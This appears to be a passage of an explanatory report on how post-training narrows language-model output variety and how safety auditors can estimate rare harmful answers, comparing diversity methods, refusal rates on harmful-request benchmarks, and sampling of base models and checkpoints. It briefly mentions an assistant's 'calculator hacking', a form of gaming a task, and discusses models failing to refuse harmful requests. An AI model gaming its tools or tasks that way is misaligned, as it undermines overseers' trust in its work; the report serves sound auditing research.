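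Developers can also change the training data. Skobelev and colleagues brought models close to human levels of variety with ordinary SFT on enough human answers. Yet Springer and colleagues found that adding more SFT examples made their models' stories less varied. The two results are consistent if SFT makes a model's outputs about as varied as its training data. In a controlled test, Springer and colleagues trained models on about 200,000 stories covering 5, 14 or 48 topics. After ordinary SFT, models trained on more topics also wrote about a wider variety of topics.

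### Keeping the base model's range of subjects

Springer and colleagues' remedy, annotation-anchored training, separates choosing a subject from writing about it. During pretraining, each passage comes with short tags, such as its topic and location, so the model learns to produce a wide range of tags. During SFT, the model learns to write good answers that fit the tags, but it isn't trained to predict the tags. The finished model generates tags for a prompt, then writes an answer that fits them.

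The researchers measured the entropy of eight features of the models' stories, including the setting, genre and main character's name. The last column gives the share of the lost entropy that the method restored.

| Parameters | Base model | Ordinary SFT | Annotation-anchored | Loss restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
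| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

The paper's headline figure of 85 per cent comes from the largest model, and the two smaller models recovered less. Average accuracy on standard benchmarks stayed within about 1.5 points of ordinary SFT at every size. The method depends on having tags during pretraining and worked much less well on models pretrained without them, so it cannot easily repair an existing model. All the models tested were far smaller than current commercial ones.

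### Rewarding variety in preference training

Preference training can reward variety as well as quality. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes DivPO, which favours good but rare answers when selecting training examples, and CRPO, which rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) continues pretraining on varied creative writing, then uses reinforcement learning to encourage different stories.

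Dierking and colleagues instead let the developer set a target for how often each view should appear. Training then maximises the reward while keeping the model's mix of views close to that target. In their experiments, the method improved the reward on one cultural value and moved the model's views on another closer to the target.

These methods depend on a judge or reward model to distinguish good rare answers from bad ones. If it gives a harmful answer a high score, training could make that answer more common along with the legitimate alternatives.

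### Story patterns that stay collapsed

Diversity scores can rise while some kinds of variety remain lost. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference, found that the emotional arcs and openings of stories remained collapsed even after training designed to preserve diversity. The paper's preliminary explanation is that training exploits and amplifies preferences hidden in the reward signal, and that the usual measures of wording and embedding distance do not detect the resulting collapse.

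Diversity measures can also diverge in the other direction. In the Olmo 3 study, Karouzos and colleagues found that post-training made the embeddings of stories much more similar, but the contradiction scores stayed above 1, at 1.12 for Think and 1.02 for Instruct, so the stories were still logically distinct. An auditor who wants varied advice on a dangerous task should measure the variety of the advice, because a general diversity score could rise without the advice becoming more varied.

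### Harmful answers from more varied models

Klypa and Cherednichenko also tested their models on 100 harmful requests from each of two benchmarks, with ten answers per request. For four of the six models, the percentage of requests that the model did not refuse was at least 86 with every loss. The table shows this percentage for the other two. Focal loss uses the second part of TOFU without the sharpening.

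| Model and loss | Different answers, out of 10 | MaliciousInstruct (%) | HarmBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B, standard | 6.5 | 54.4 | 82.2 |
| Qwen-3-8B, focal | 7.4 | 54.3 | 79.2 |
| Qwen-3-8B, GEM | 7.6 | 61.9 | 83.4 |
| Qwen-3-8B, TOFU | 7.9 | 56.8 | 79.5 |
| Phi-4, standard | 5.8 | 49.3 | 79.4 |
| Phi-4, focal | 7.1 | 52.8 | 81.2 |
| Phi-4, GEM | 7.2 | 56.7 | 82.2 |
| Phi-4, TOFU | 7.5 | 52.4 | 81.7 |

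The paper concludes that TOFU does not increase harmful answers in these models, but on MaliciousInstruct the rates of harmful answers are 2.4 and 3.1 points higher with TOFU than with the standard loss. If each rate is an average over 1,000 answers, the standard error of a difference is up to about 2.2 points, so these increases could be due to chance. GEM's increases of 7.5 and 7.4 points are less likely to be due to chance, although differences between training runs could also contribute.

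Greater variety does not fully explain the pattern, because TOFU gave more varied answers than GEM but fewer harmful ones on both benchmarks. Failures to refuse were also common with every loss function, so the results provide little evidence about harmful answers that occur once in a million samples.

There is less evidence for the other remedies. Zhang and colleagues report that Verbalized Sampling did not compromise safety. If so, it may be a poor way to draw out the harmful answers an auditor is looking for. The main experiments on chat templates and annotation-anchored training measured diversity, quality and accuracy, not harmful answers. Larsen's study of refusals offers only indirect evidence about temperature. It found that Llama's responses to harmful requests became less consistent as the temperature rose.

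### Eliciting an answer and estimating its frequency

Getting an answer with a special prompt shows that the model can produce it, but not how often it does so in normal use. When Zhang and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro directly to roll a die, it kept giving the same number, but with Verbalized Sampling the numbers were spread almost evenly. The Verbalized Sampling results would be a very poor guide to what users get when they ask for a roll.

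The probabilities a model writes next to its answers can mislead in the same way. Claude 4 Sonnet's stated probabilities for US states closely matched how often each state appeared in a large collection of pretraining text. But when models had to name a single state, they kept choosing a few, such as California and Texas, so the stated probabilities were further from the chance that a user would receive each state.

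The overall rate of a harmful answer depends on which prompts users send:

overall rate = Σ (share of users' prompts) × (elicitation probability for that prompt)

Suppose one wasp question in 10,000 asks for a list of unlikely answers, and a fifth of those lists include petrol. These list prompts add about 1 in 50,000 to the overall rate of petrol answers. This is negligible if the plain question produces the petrol answer once in 1,000 samples. But if the plain question produces it once in a million, the list prompts account for about 95 per cent of petrol answers.

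Special prompts are most useful for finding out whether a behaviour is still possible or which failures to look for. The auditor can then measure how often each failure occurs with ordinary prompts and settings. If users could plausibly send the special prompt themselves, a harmful answer to it also counts as a failure.

An auditor with access to the token probabilities can correct for some changes directly. In the wasp example, weighting each petrol answer sampled at temperature 2 by 0.001/0.025, or about 0.04, turns the observed 2.5 per cent back into 0.1 per cent. For an answer produced with a special prompt, the auditor can calculate the probability of the same text after the plain question. This probability is only a lower bound on how often the model gives that advice, because the model could express it in other words.

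Special prompts can mislead in both directions. Asking for improbable answers may lead the model to invent something it would almost never say otherwise. A list with no harmful answers may only mean that the model's refusal training also applies to lists.

Releasing a more varied model would also put users at risk. If the wasp model returned to its original mix of answers, auditors would find the petrol answer easily, but one user in ten would receive it. A developer could keep the varied version for audits and release the narrower one. The audit might then find more kinds of failure, but the failure rates it measured would not apply to the released model.

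### Sampling base models and earlier checkpoints

Developers already have a more varied version of each assistant, its base model. A few answers from the base model can be enough to show an auditor a kind of failure that the finished assistant would rarely produce. The auditor could list these failures and then test the assistant for each one, using varied prompts or the methods for estimating rare outputs.

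The list will miss behaviours that post-training introduces. For example, a base model that has never used a web browser as a tool is unlikely to show the "calculator hacking" that OpenAI found in its assistants. The list may also include many failures that do not matter, because much of a base model's variety can come from mistakes, as in the Olmo 3 programming results.

A fair comparison requires giving the base model an assistant-style opening, but that opening can remove the variety the auditor wants, as it did for the metaphors about time in Fortier and colleagues' study.

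Checkpoints saved between training stages can show when a behaviour changed. If harmful answers become rare after SFT and common again after reinforcement learning, the reward is a good place to look for the cause. If harmful answers first appear at a late checkpoint, sampling the base model would probably not have revealed them. Dierking and colleagues' experiment also shows that testing each checkpoint with and without steering is useful, because default behaviour and steerability can change at different rates.

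If both the data and the training method changed between two checkpoints, comparing the checkpoints does not show which one caused a difference. Results from one training recipe also may not apply to another, as the two Olmo lines showed. Outside auditors can make these comparisons on open model families such as Olmo and Tulu, but for most commercial models they would need the developer's help.

Auditors also need large samples at every checkpoint to detect rare failures. If training reduced a failure's frequency from one in 1,000 answers to one in 10,000, an auditor who drew 3,000 answers at the later checkpoint would have a 74 per cent chance of missing it.
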